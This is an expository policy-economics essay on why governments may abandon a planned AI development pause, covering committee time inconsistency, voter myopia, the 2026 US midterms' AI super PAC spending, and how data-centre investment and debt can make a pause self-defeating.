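The second mechanism can work without elections. For example, the two members of a committee might agree that a pause would bring a loss of 10 and, one period later, a benefit of 13. The patient member has a discount factor of 0.95 and the impatient member 0.55. The committee follows the average of their valuations, so its weights on this period, the next and the one after are 1, 0.75 and 0.6025, where the last is the average of 0.95² and 0.55².

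| | Patient member | Impatient member | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing now | +2.35 | −2.85 | −0.25 |
| Pausing next period, judged now | +2.23 | −1.57 | +0.33 |

The committee refuses to pause now but approves a pause for the next period. When that period comes, it will face the same choice again and refuse. The patient member supports the pause throughout, while the impatient member always opposes it. The committee's decision changes because the impatient member cares little about anything distant and so objects less strongly to a later pause. The further ahead the committee looks, the more closely its judgement follows that of its most patient member.

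Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that time inconsistency is hard to avoid in groups whose members have different discount factors. Their theorem covers any efficient method of combining the members' preferences into a single measure of value, where "efficient" means that the group prefers one option to another whenever all its members do. Every such method is either time-inconsistent or dictatorial, meaning that it follows one member's preferences and ignores those of everyone with a different discount factor.

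Giving the group a compromise discount factor does not help. A working paper by Jackson and Yariv (2011) shows this with an extreme case in which one member cares only about the present, with a factor of 0, and another cares equally about all periods, with a factor of 1. A proposed change brings +1 now, −6 in the next period and +6 in the one after. Each member values the change at +1, but a group with a factor of 0.5 values it at 1 − 3 + 1.5 = −0.5 and rejects it, even though both members want it. Jackson and Yariv prove that, when outcomes stretch over enough periods, any group factor that differs from every member's own leads to some conflict of this sort.

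The theorem covers groups that weigh how much each member stands to gain or lose, as a cabinet might when it bargains. Majority voting counts only which side each member takes. Nobody on the committee changes sides about the pause, so a vote by a larger committee would have the same result on both dates.

Another weakness of voting is that majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three members have factors of 0, 0.5 and 1, and compare the existing plan with the change above and with a second change that brings +2, −6 and +3. A majority prefers the first change to the existing plan, a majority prefers the second change to the first, and a majority prefers the existing plan to the second change. A legislature with such members could adopt a pause, amend it and repeal it without any member changing their preferences.

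### How much disagreement it takes

The committee reverses itself only if its members differ greatly in patience and the pause's costs and benefits are closely balanced. If the pause costs 10, the committee approves it one period ahead and then refuses it only when the benefit is between about 12.4 and 13.3. It would carry out the pause in the main example, whose benefit is 14. With less extreme factors of 0.95 and 0.85, the range narrows to 11.08 to 11.11. The range is wider for plans made long in advance, but with these factors it stays within 10.5 to 11.1. A politician with a β of 0.65, however, abandons any pause whose benefit is between 10.5 and 16.2. Unless committee members differ very sharply in patience, the prospect of losing office is therefore the more likely reason for a government to abandon a clearly worthwhile pause.

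*Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014) tested whether people who choose for a group behave as the theory predicts. Sixty participants acted as "social planners", choosing between sets of payments for three group members. The researchers assigned each member a discount factor and showed the planners what each option would be worth to each member, so nobody had to wait for money.

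In one pair of choices, a planner decided whether two group members, with discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9 per period, would each receive 105 immediately or 160 one period later. The early option was worth 105 to each member, and the late one was worth 32 to the first and 144 to the second. A planner who simply adds up these values picks the early option, by 210 to 176. When both options were delayed by one period, the earlier one was worth 21 and 95 and the later one 6 and 130, so the same planner switches to the later option, by 136 to 116. Over a third of participants made both of these choices. Across all the pairs of this kind, three-quarters of the sixty planners showed a present bias, and only one was time-consistent. About a third acted as though they cared only about the total, while the others also disliked inequality between members.

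### Whether a group can keep to its plan

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency is too demanding. They distinguish time consistency itself from two other properties:

- Time invariance: the group ranks future prospects in the same way at whatever date it considers them.
- Stationarity: at any one date, putting two options off by the same amount does not change which one the group prefers.

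Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Jackson and Yariv require stationarity and take time invariance for granted. A group that respects its members' differing patience cannot have stationary preferences, as the committee shows when it prefers a pause in the next period but not in this one. The group must therefore give up either time invariance or time consistency. Their theorem shows that it loses time consistency if it keeps time invariance, but it can stick to its plans if it gives up time invariance.

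To carry out its original plan, the group has to change how much each member counts. Millner and Heal show that the group must multiply each member's weight by that member's discount factor every period, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. The committee starts with equal weights. One period later, the patient member must have 63 per cent of the weight and the impatient member 37 per cent. The pause is then worth +0.44, so the committee carries it out. After five periods, the patient member has 94 per cent of the weight.

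Millner and Heal point out that this is equivalent to giving both members equal weight and counting their welfare from the day the plan began, even though it looks unfair to the impatient member. They imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ada spends hers quickly while Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner with time-invariant preferences would ignore the past and divide what is left equally again, taking Bertha's savings to pay for more of Ada's luxuries. They think most people would want the planner to keep the original division.

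Millner and Heal also object that the experiment's participants made one-off choices between fixed options. Their answers therefore show a failure of stationarity, which is expected of anyone who takes account of members with different discount factors. To test time consistency, the researchers would have had to let participants choose a plan, deliver its first instalment and then ask whether they wanted to continue. Millner and Heal find some support for their view in a 2014 study of household spending by Adams and colleagues. The data did not fit a model of households with fixed weights and a common discount factor, but often did fit one in which the weights shifted over time.

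Their reply is less helpful for a government's plan to pause. Millner and Heal themselves think time invariance may describe decisions well when one group of people succeeds another. In their example, a country finds a large oil deposit, and each generation decides how much to extract by weighing only the opinions of those alive at the time. Successive cabinets are in a similar position, since a new minister has no obvious reason to accept a smaller say because a predecessor was impatient. A coalition that lasts a full term could agree at the start to give its more patient party a growing share of influence over the pause, but the other party would have to accept losing influence just when the pause required sacrifices.

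## Whether voters reward politicians for preventing future harm

Theories of electoral short-termism usually assume that voters notice what they lose from a policy now and give little credit for prevented harm. If so, a government that paused AI development would lose votes over the economic output it gave up and gain few for the accident it prevented. Political scientists have tested this assumption mainly on disasters and pensions, and their results support only part of it.

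### Disaster relief and disaster preparedness

Natural disasters suit such a test because governments spend money both before and after them. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined county results from the five US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of federal spending and disaster damage. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They added up each kind of spending per person in the three years before an election and tested whether the president's party did better in counties that received more.

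Counties differ in many ways that affect both votes and spending, so the study compared each county with itself across elections and removed nationwide changes. It also controlled for disaster damage and the party's previous vote share.

Voters rewarded spending on relief. An increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. The same increase in preparedness spending brought no detectable gain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval running from a loss of about 0.6 points to a gain of about 0.1. That range rules out a reward as large as the one for relief, but it does not show that voters punish prevention.

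Voters' indifference is probably expensive. Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 of preparedness reduced damage by $7.37 within a single four-year election cycle, with a margin of error from about $1.60 to $13. Including later years, the estimate rose to about $15, assuming that money earns 4 per cent a year and the protection loses 6 per cent of its value a year. The one-cycle figure is an average, so the next project might achieve less if governments had already paid for the most urgent ones. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

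Healy and Malhotra call these voters myopic, but mean only that voters are unwilling to spend money on a disaster before it happens. If voters had short memories, spending in the last year before an election should have affected their votes more than earlier spending, but it did not. Voters also did not reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, even though the incumbent could easily have claimed credit for them. Relief won votes only when it was paid directly to individuals, not when it funded shared purposes such as clearing debris.

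Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending went to individuals, so the study does not show whether voters neglect preparedness because its benefits lie in the future or because they receive almost none of the money directly. The benefits of an AI pause would also lie in the future, and voters would receive no direct payments from it.

A disaster can make prevention popular for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64 per cent of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, including many in places that would gain little. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of voters there called flood protection the top concern. The two questions differed slightly, but the drop is too large for the wording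 to explain. If a government responded to an alarming AI accident by promising a pause in two years, few voters might still care when the date came.

### Impatience or doubt

Voters may also neglect the long term because they doubt that the promised benefits will arrive. Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, tested this explanation against impatience in a survey experiment on Social Security, the US public pension system. Participants read about a reform that would raise taxes and trim benefits slightly now to avoid larger tax rises and cuts later. The researchers randomly varied how far off the crisis was.

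An earlier conference paper, *Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2008), describes the first wave of the survey, with 1,067 American adults. Without the reform, taxes would rise by $300 a year and benefits would fall by $300 a year, starting in 5, 10 or 40 years. Participants discounted the future, but not drastically. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for the reform was 0.10 higher when these changes were 5 years away than when they were 40 years away, which is about as large as the difference between people with and without a university degree.

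Participants who trusted the government to use money wisely showed no detectable preference for the earlier benefit, while those with little trust were highly sensitive to the delay. If impatience were the reason, delay should have put off both groups. *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2013), a later summary of the research, reports that telling some participants the reform would be easy to carry out significantly shrank the effect of delay. Jacobs and Matthews found little evidence that people cared less about the future as such or expected to die before the benefits came.

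The reassurance is better evidence than the link with trust, because the researchers assigned it at random, whereas trusting people may differ from distrustful ones in other ways. But in the first wave, a similar reassurance raised people's confidence that the reform would work by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* gives some indirect support for the role of doubt. It adapted the convex time budget, a laboratory method for estimating present bias, for mass surveys. People's measured patience predicted their attitudes to a local investment with delayed benefits, but not their support for more complex policies aimed at the future.

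Healy and Malhotra's finding that timing made no difference need not contradict the survey. *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* notes that their disaster study compared spending dates only about two years apart, which may have been too short a gap for an effect to show.

Impatience and doubt need different remedies, but a poll may not distinguish them. In the main example, a pause brings a loss of 10 and then a benefit of 14 one period later. On the day of the pause, a patient voter who sees only a 60 per cent chance that the benefit will arrive values it at −2.02, the same as a voter with a β of 0.6. Both would tell a pollster that they oppose the pause.

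Suppose inspectors could confirm that rival developers had stopped too, and this raised the doubtful voter's estimate of the chance of success to 85 per cent. That voter would now value the pause at +1.31 and support it. The inspections would not change the present-biased voter's valuation, because that voter never doubted the benefit. If the benefit instead arrived at the same time as the cost, the present-biased voter would value the pause at +4, but the doubtful voter would still oppose it, at −1.6.

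Doubt among voters should lead governments to promise too little, because it counts against a pause from the start. Present bias counts against a pause only when it falls due, so it should lead governments to break promises they have already made. The Social Security experiment cannot show how many voters would turn against a plan once it fell due, because its reform imposed costs immediately and no participant had to approve a later sacrifice and then decide whether to go through with it.

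If doubt is the main obstacle, binding a government could make a costly policy more popular as well as harder to abandon. In follow-up studies, Jacobs and Matthews found that Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes for education or the environment if the law required a trust fund to hold the money for that purpose. They were also more willing to pay higher fuel taxes for infrastructure if their local government, rather than Congress, would oversee the work. In Jacobs and Matthews's explanation (*Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context*, 2017), time inconsistency leaves people unsure that the promised benefits will arrive, so their support depends on the institutions that will carry out the policy.

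### Politicians with longer horizons

Term length matters as well as voters' choices, because a politician who expects to leave office soon has less reason to start work that brings benefits later. Comparing countries with long and short terms cannot test this well, because countries choose their terms for reasons that may also affect how politicians behave. *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians* (Dal Bó and Rossi, 2011) uses a better comparison from Argentina, where lotteries twice decided how long legislators would serve.

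When democracy returned in 1983, Argentina elected all 254 members of its lower house at once. A lottery then gave half the members two-year terms and the rest four-year terms, so that half the seats would again come up for election every two years. In 2001, another lottery gave 71 senators terms of two, four or six years. The researchers compared members' work during the first two years, when those with short and long terms served together.

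Argentine legislators with longer terms worked harder, according to *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised studies. They scored higher on a combined index of effort, by 0.21 standard deviations in the lower house and 0.46 in the Senate. In the lower house, a four-year term raised committee attendance by 6.3 percentage points from a base of 50.8 per cent and nearly doubled the number of a member's bills that became law, adding 0.67 per member.

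Campaigning does not seem to explain this, even though members with two-year terms soon had to seek re-election. The gap in the lower house did not widen in the second year, when they would have been campaigning, and senators with six-year terms outworked those with four-year terms before either group had an election to fight. The effect was also larger in competitive seats, where members with short terms were more likely to have short careers. In an earlier working paper, *Term Length and Political Performance*, Dal Bó and Rossi (2008) note that a bill took an average of 327 days to pass and that only a quarter of the lower-house members won re-election. A member with a two-year term could therefore easily lose the seat before seeing results.

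Titiunik (2016) studied similar lotteries in US state legislatures. Dal Bó and Rossi report that her earlier results for Arkansas and Texas, on abstentions and the number of bills introduced, were in the same direction as their own. Neither study measured whether longer terms made legislators more willing to impose burdens now to prevent later harm. A diligent legislator may use the extra time to pass bills that bring quick benefits.

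Term limits provide a different test because they remove the next election. In *How Elections Matter* (2006), John List and Daniel Sturm compared environmental spending under US governors who could run again and those who could not. In states with many committed environmentalists, governors spent more when they faced re-election, and in states with few, they spent less. This suggests that a minority who vote on a single issue can make politicians attend to it, even if most voters decide on other grounds. It also means that freeing politicians from elections does not reliably make them more protective of the environment.

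### What voters said about AI in November 2026

Americans elected a new Congress on 3 November 2026, after a year of disputes over data centres and a series of AI-enabled cyberattacks. According to NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, reports that 58 per cent of voters in Ohio, 56 per cent in Texas and 55 per cent in Mississippi expected AI to hurt society.

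Few voters treated AI as their main concern. The Cato Institute cites an October poll by the *New York Times* and Siena in which less than 1 per cent named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. In a Gallup poll, the subject came tenth out of eleven. Yet 55 per cent of Ohio voters said in the exit poll that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. These answers are compatible because a voter can call several issues major and still decide on the cost of living. List and Sturm's result suggests that even a very small group could matter in a close race if its members would switch parties over AI.

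These questions reveal little about support for preventing a future catastrophe. Someone who expects AI to harm society may be thinking of lost jobs, higher power bills, cyberattacks or human extinction, and the Ohio question also asked about AI and data centres together. To separate these concerns, a poll would have to describe a specific danger, vary how far off it was and ask what people would give up to avoid it, as Jacobs and Matthews did with pensions.

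Local votes on data centres have the same problem. NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted to restrict them, while *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. The Cato Institute notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to rules on zoning and approval. Residents who block a data centre immediately avoid its noise, land use and electricity demand, so they can have reason to vote for a ban without caring about the distant future. The restriction also may not slow AI development if companies can build elsewhere.

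Catastrophic risk featured in the campaign. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia who won decisively, spoke in his victory speech of technology leaders who build bunkers while warning of human extinction. His win shows that a candidate can raise the subject and win, but not that raising it gained him votes.

### What campaign money bought

Two networks of super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, fought over AI policy. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation and has backing from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter regulation, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. NDTV Profit and Stan give these figures:

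| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's primary in New York | Over $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

The totals depend on what each source includes. Stan cites a tracker's figure of $79 million for AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats, which is well below the sum of the two totals in the table.

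Leading the Future had a higher success rate mainly because it supported many candidates in safe seats, who would probably have won without it. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated a few days before the election that only 5 per cent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. Molly White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, uses the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC to show how misleading such success rates can be. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. She concludes that most of the money AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent on competitive races backed losing candidates.

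According to Stan, Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, its largest expenditure in a competitive general election. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost in a strongly Republican state. In the New York primary, however, Leading the Future helped to defeat Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear defeat for regulation.

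A national swing makes the November results even harder to interpret. Democrats won both the House and the Senate, so many Republicans in close races would have lost whatever they said about AI. Stan cites *Fortune* magazine's tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans supported by either network lost, as one would expect if party mattered more than AI policy. Voters in Ohio, Texas and Mississippi who called AI a major factor were more likely to vote Democratic, but this may be because people who already planned to vote Democratic were more willing to name AI. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says opposition to data centres helped shape key races. Measuring that influence would require comparing districts that had similar voters and candidates but differed in how much AI featured in the campaign.

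### How each side read the result

Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". His best evidence is that candidates known for regulating AI won seats in Congress despite a well-funded campaign against regulation. Two of them, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, had each led work on a major state AI law. Their wins show that supporting regulation need not end a political career, but not that voters rewarded them for it, especially since Public First outspent its rival by these counts and still lost its most expensive race.

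Leading the Future backed 41 winning candidates, though they may not all vote as its donors hope. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the main beneficiaries of its spending, called for federal guardrails on AI. Byron Donalds, whose campaign for governor of Florida received over $2 million in supportive advertising, endorsed state regulations that the network's funders oppose. Some industry leaders seemed to doubt that the money had helped. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was not working.

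Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective predicted that members of Congress would now fear voters more than the industry's money. His prediction is about how politicians see voters, so it could prove right even if AI decided very few races. But fear of voters who dislike data centres gives politicians much more reason to restrict data centres than to carry out a pause that burdens those voters now and whose benefits they may never notice.

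Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, stressed that regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The network can therefore hope to block a bill with a minority of friendly senators, even if most voters support it. The same threshold would protect a pause that had already become law, since opponents would normally need 60 votes to repeal it.

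## How investment made in advance undermines a planned pause

A government can abandon its best plan even if it has no present bias, expects to stay in office and has voters' support. This can happen when the people affected by the plan look ahead. If AI companies doubt that a pause will happen, they build more data centres, which can make the pause too costly to carry out. The money they spend on these centres is a sunk investment, meaning they cannot recover it if policy changes.

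### Houses on a flood plain

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the problem with a flood plain where the government would prefer nobody to live. If people build houses there, the government's best response is to protect them with expensive dams and levees. It could announce that it will never do so, and if people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But they can work out that once the houses exist, the government will prefer paying for protection to letting them flood. Unless a law forbids construction, people therefore build on the flood plain and the government ends up paying for the dams and levees.

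The government makes the best available choice at each point and still ends up with an outcome it wanted to avoid. Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness is not the cause, because their policymakers consider how each decision affects the entire future. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem can arise without disagreement too, even in a society of identical households with identical tastes.

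In a simplified version of their mathematics, people make a decision x₁ in the first period, based partly on the policy π₂ that they expect in the second. S is the welfare of society. A government with discretion, meaning freedom to choose whatever looks best at each date, waits until the second period and takes x₁ as given. It adjusts π₂ until a further small change would bring no gain:

∂S/∂π₂ = 0

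A government that could bind itself in advance would also count the effect of the expected policy on people's earlier decisions:

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂x₁/∂π₂ × ∂S/∂x₁) = 0

In the flood plain example, x₁ is the number of houses and π₂ is the amount of flood protection. The extra term covers the houses that people build only because they expect protection. It drops out in the second period because those houses are already there. The two conditions lead to the same policy only if the expected policy does not affect what people do in the first period, or if what they do then does not affect welfare.

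Kydland and Prescott's best-known application is to inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its normal level only when inflation is higher than people expected, so a government has reason to surprise them. People foresee this and expect high inflation, so the country gets the inflation without the fall in unemployment. Hirth works through a version of this model in a thesis on the time inconsistency of climate policy, and finds that if everyone already expects inflation, a government that holds prices steady loses more in output than it gains from stable prices.

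Governments do keep some promises of this kind, such as patents. Once an invention exists, society would gain from letting everyone use it freely, but fewer people would invent things if they expected to lose their patents. Kydland and Prescott note that few people would seriously propose cancelling patents for the sake of that gain. The usual debate is about how long patents in general should last, rather than whether to honor the patent on an invention that already exists.

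### A pause that depends on what companies expect

The same reasoning applies to a planned AI pause. Suppose the pause has a benefit of 12 and a cost of 4 + 0.1K, where K is the data-centre capacity that companies have built by the time the pause is due. The 4 covers losses that do not depend on capacity, and 0.1K is the output the country loses because data centres stand partly idle. Companies can build 50 units of capacity that would be profitable even with a pause, and another 50 that would be profitable only if training continues.

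| What companies expect | Capacity built (K) | Cost of pausing | Net value of pausing | What the government does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pause | 50 | 9 | +3 | Pauses |
| No pause | 100 | 14 | −2 | Continues |

Companies' expectations about the pause are self-fulfilling. If they expect a pause, they build little, and the pause remains worthwhile. If they expect no pause, they build 100 units, and the government drops the pause because it would now leave the country worse off than continuing. The government makes the right choice in both cases. It would have paused if the companies had believed it, so dropping the pause does not show that the government was insincere or that the companies were shrewd about politics.

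The pause breaks even when K is 80, and a small company acting alone cannot move K far enough to change the outcome. If everyone else expects a pause and one company builds an extra unit, K rises to 51, the pause is still worth +2.9 and the company is left with an unprofitable data centre. If everyone else expects no pause and one company holds back, K falls to 99, the pause is still worth −1.9 and the company has given up a profitable project. Its best choice is therefore to do what it expects the others to do, even if it would welcome a pause.

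Larger companies have more influence, but one alone may not have enough to secure the pause. Suppose four equal companies do all the building, each with 12.5 units of projects that depend on continued training. If they all expect no pause and one holds back, K is 87.5 and the government still continues. If two hold back, K is 75 and the pause goes ahead. Each would hold back only if it were confident that another would too.

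The government does not have to remove all doubt. Suppose companies differ in caution, so that capacity falls steadily as their shared estimate of the chance of a pause, q, rises:

K = 100 − 50q

If q is 50 per cent, companies build 75 units and the pause is worth +0.5. If q is 30 per cent, they build 85 and it is worth −0.5. The pause is worthwhile only if q is above 40 per cent. A rumour that lowered companies' estimate from 50 to 30 per cent could therefore stop a pause that would otherwise have happened, even though nothing about the models or the government's intentions had changed. A law that kept capacity below 80 units would make the pause worthwhile whatever companies expected, and so would serve the same purpose as the missing law against building on the flood plain.

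Companies that believe a pause is coming can use a long notice period to cancel projects it would make unprofitable, but companies that doubt the announcement can use that time to build the capacity that defeats the pause. A government with little credibility may therefore do better with a pause that starts soon, before companies can build much more.

### Carbon policies that investors doubt

Climate policy has a similar problem, except that governments usually want companies to invest. *Credible carbon policy* (Helm, Hepburn and Mash, 2003) attributes it to three features of carbon policy: governments have several goals, companies cannot reverse energy investments, and governments can later go back on the taxes or permit limits they promised. In an example from their working paper, *Time inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation* (2003), a high carbon tax would persuade companies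 to invest in low-carbon technology, but once they have invested, the government can cut the tax to lower energy prices or win an election. Companies that foresee the cut do not invest. Helm and colleagues propose delegating carbon policy to a separate agency.

Investors have had good reason to be sceptical of government commitments. LSE's *How to make UK energy policy more predictable again* reports that a British government repeatedly confirmed its commitment to carbon capture and storage, the last time only a week before it withdrew support. An earlier government had cut solar subsidies almost overnight. Sudden changes like these left investors with substantial sunk costs.

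A government that breaks its promise might set a tax above or below the level it promised. In the formal model of Helm and colleagues, as Hirth presents it, the government cares about consumers, tax revenue and pollution. Once companies have installed their equipment, they can no longer avoid a higher tax by choosing cleaner technology. If the government values an extra pound of revenue more than a pound in private hands, it will raise the tax above the promised level, and companies that expect this will invest too much in efficiency. Hirth disputes the model's conclusion that only the value of public money matters, because installed equipment also changes how consumers and emissions respond to the tax.

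A government might treat AI companies more harshly once they have built their data centres, because they cannot move the buildings abroad. It could tax them heavily or attach new safety conditions to their electricity supply. If companies feared this, they would build less, which would make a pause easier to carry out. So sunk investment weakens a planned pause only if the government values the data centres' output more than the leverage it has gained over their owners.

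In *All or nothing*, Kalkuhl, Steckel and Edenhofer (2020) study carbon taxes that threaten to create stranded assets, which are investments that lose their value early because circumstances or policies change. They model the energy sector on its own and assume that the government cares about tax revenue or gives weight to companies that lobby it. Such a government will depart from a carbon tax it announced earlier if the tax would strand assets. Investors foresee this, so the government can credibly announce only a tax of zero or one so high that nobody invests in fossil energy.

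The prospect of stranded assets drives this result, even though no assets are stranded in the final outcome. Under a zero tax, fossil investments keep their value, and under a prohibitive tax, nobody makes them. Investors may therefore have influenced AI policy even if no data centres are abandoned, because none has to close if companies overbuild and the government then cancels its pause.

In the model, which of the two taxes survives depends on the lobbying power of people who own land and fossil resources. Lobbying by fossil or renewable energy companies makes no difference, and neither does the government's interest in revenue. This result is hard to apply to AI because it is unclear who the equivalent owners would be, though they might include people who control sites with a large electricity connection. A temporary pause also differs from a permanent carbon tax because data centres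 can return to training when the pause ends.

### What companies had committed by late 2026

Four companies, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, account for much of the construction. According to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, they spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. He compares their spending plans for the full year, in billions of dollars, as they stood in January and in October:

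| | January | October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | At least 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Total | At least 640 | 720–740 |

Major developers endorsed slower frontier development in September, yet the companies' combined investment plans barely changed between July and October. Microsoft made the only cut, of $5 billion, because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. This suggests that the companies either did not expect a binding pause or thought they could use the capacity anyway. The evidence is weak, however, because a company can do little in September about data centres it is due to pay for by December.

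NDTV Profit's *Reverse Crowding Out* (2026) reports that ICICI Bank expects the same four companies and Oracle to spend $1.069 trillion in 2027 and $1.184 trillion in 2028. If a government announced at the end of 2026 that it would impose a pause two years later, these five companies alone would invest another $2.25 trillion before it began, unless the announcement changed their plans.

Until recently, such companies could comfortably pay for construction from their operating cash flow. ICICI Bank puts their capital spending at 45 per cent of that cash flow in 2022–2025, but expects 90 per cent in 2026 and 104 per cent in 2027. They are borrowing to cover the gap. The Bank of England expects the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest data-centre networks, to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good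 credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that a broader Federal Reserve measure of debt related to advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023.

Companies also make long-term promises that do not count as debt. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, from the Bank for International Settlements, describes a common arrangement in which a separate company borrows to build or buy a data centre. The hyperscaler usually owns only a minority of it, but commits to a long lease or to buying computing capacity for years, and may guarantee some of the payments. EconoTimes cites Federal Reserve figures of more than $1 trillion for leases that have not yet begun and more than $2 trillion for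 guarantees and contract commitments. Meta alone has disclosed about $347 billion in leases on unfinished projects, according to The Business Times' *The huge lurking leverage of AI hyperscalers*.

The Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' total exposure at more than $4 trillion, according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) explains that this figure is the sum of existing debt and promised future payments, not a loss. Much of the money is for capacity that nobody has built yet. If a pause stopped that construction, the country would save the steel, chips and electricity, even if the companies still owed money under their contracts. Society's loss would be far smaller than the exposure, but ministers would hear from every creditor who expected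 to be paid.

Share prices and economic growth also depend on AI. The Bank of England said in November that AI investment was supporting global growth, and that share prices relied heavily on technology companies earning the profits that investors expected from AI, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. In The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026), Mark Malek, chief investment officer of Siebert Financial, warned that even a moderate slowdown in construction could shock financial markets. A pause would probably slow construction at least that much.

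Recent falls in share prices give a rough idea of how far such a shock might spread. World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫* reports that companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one week in November before partly recovering. The Bank of England found only limited effects on other markets, but warned that a more severe fall could force investors to sell government bonds and other assets. This suggests that the financial system can absorb a large loss on AI shares, at least for a short time, but it might cope less well with a pause that also left borrowers unable to repay their debts.

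Investors might not all oppose a pause. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost nearly $500 billion in market value in a day after reporting slower growth in advertising, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). Meta's shares fell 10 per cent after it told investors that it would invest even more aggressively in AI. Some shareholders might welcome a rule that let all companies cut spending together, although chip makers and construction firms would lose business.

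### How much a pause would really cost

The cost of a pause is whatever data centres would have produced during it. Money already spent on them is not part of that cost, because it is gone whether or not the pause happens. Share prices reflect the profits that investors expect, so adding the fall in the companies' share prices would count much of the same loss twice. Bankruptcies or a credit shortage would be an additional cost if they harmed businesses unrelated to AI.

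During a pause on training new models, data centres could still run existing ones. In the example, 100 units of idle capacity cost the country 10, and the pause breaks even at a cost of 8. If running existing models recovered more than a fifth of the lost output, the government would go ahead with the pause even though companies had expected it not to, so their doubt would no longer be self-fulfilling. If half of the output were recoverable, the pause would be worth +3, the same as in the original example when companies believed it would happen.

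Demand for existing models was growing fast in late 2026. Alphabet's models were processing almost 32 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a minute, four times as many as a year earlier, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled. Meta warned that its AI assistant, Muse, needed an enormous amount of computing power, The Business Times reports.

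Those figures do not show how much capacity would be used during a pause. If every developer switched its training chips to serving customers at once, the price of computing would fall, and some of the capacity might earn little. Demand also grew while companies were regularly releasing better models, and it might level off if they stopped. But the capacity needs to keep only a fifth of its value to save the pause in the example, which seems a modest requirement for a pause of a year or so.

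Chips wear out or become obsolete much faster than power stations. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) puts the useful life of AI hardware at four to six years. If chips last five years and a fifth of the original capacity is retired each year without being replaced, 100 units shrink to 80 after one year and 60 after two. At 60 units, pausing would be worth +2. If a government lost its chance to pause because companies had overbuilt, it could regain that chance within two years, provided it could stop them from replacing old chips.

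Hirth describes a related model by Levine and colleagues, in which a utility builds a power station and its regulator is then tempted to push prices below the level that would repay the investment. The temptation is greater when equipment lasts longer, because the utility can go years without investing again. AI companies have to keep buying chips, so they can respond sooner if their expectations of the government change.

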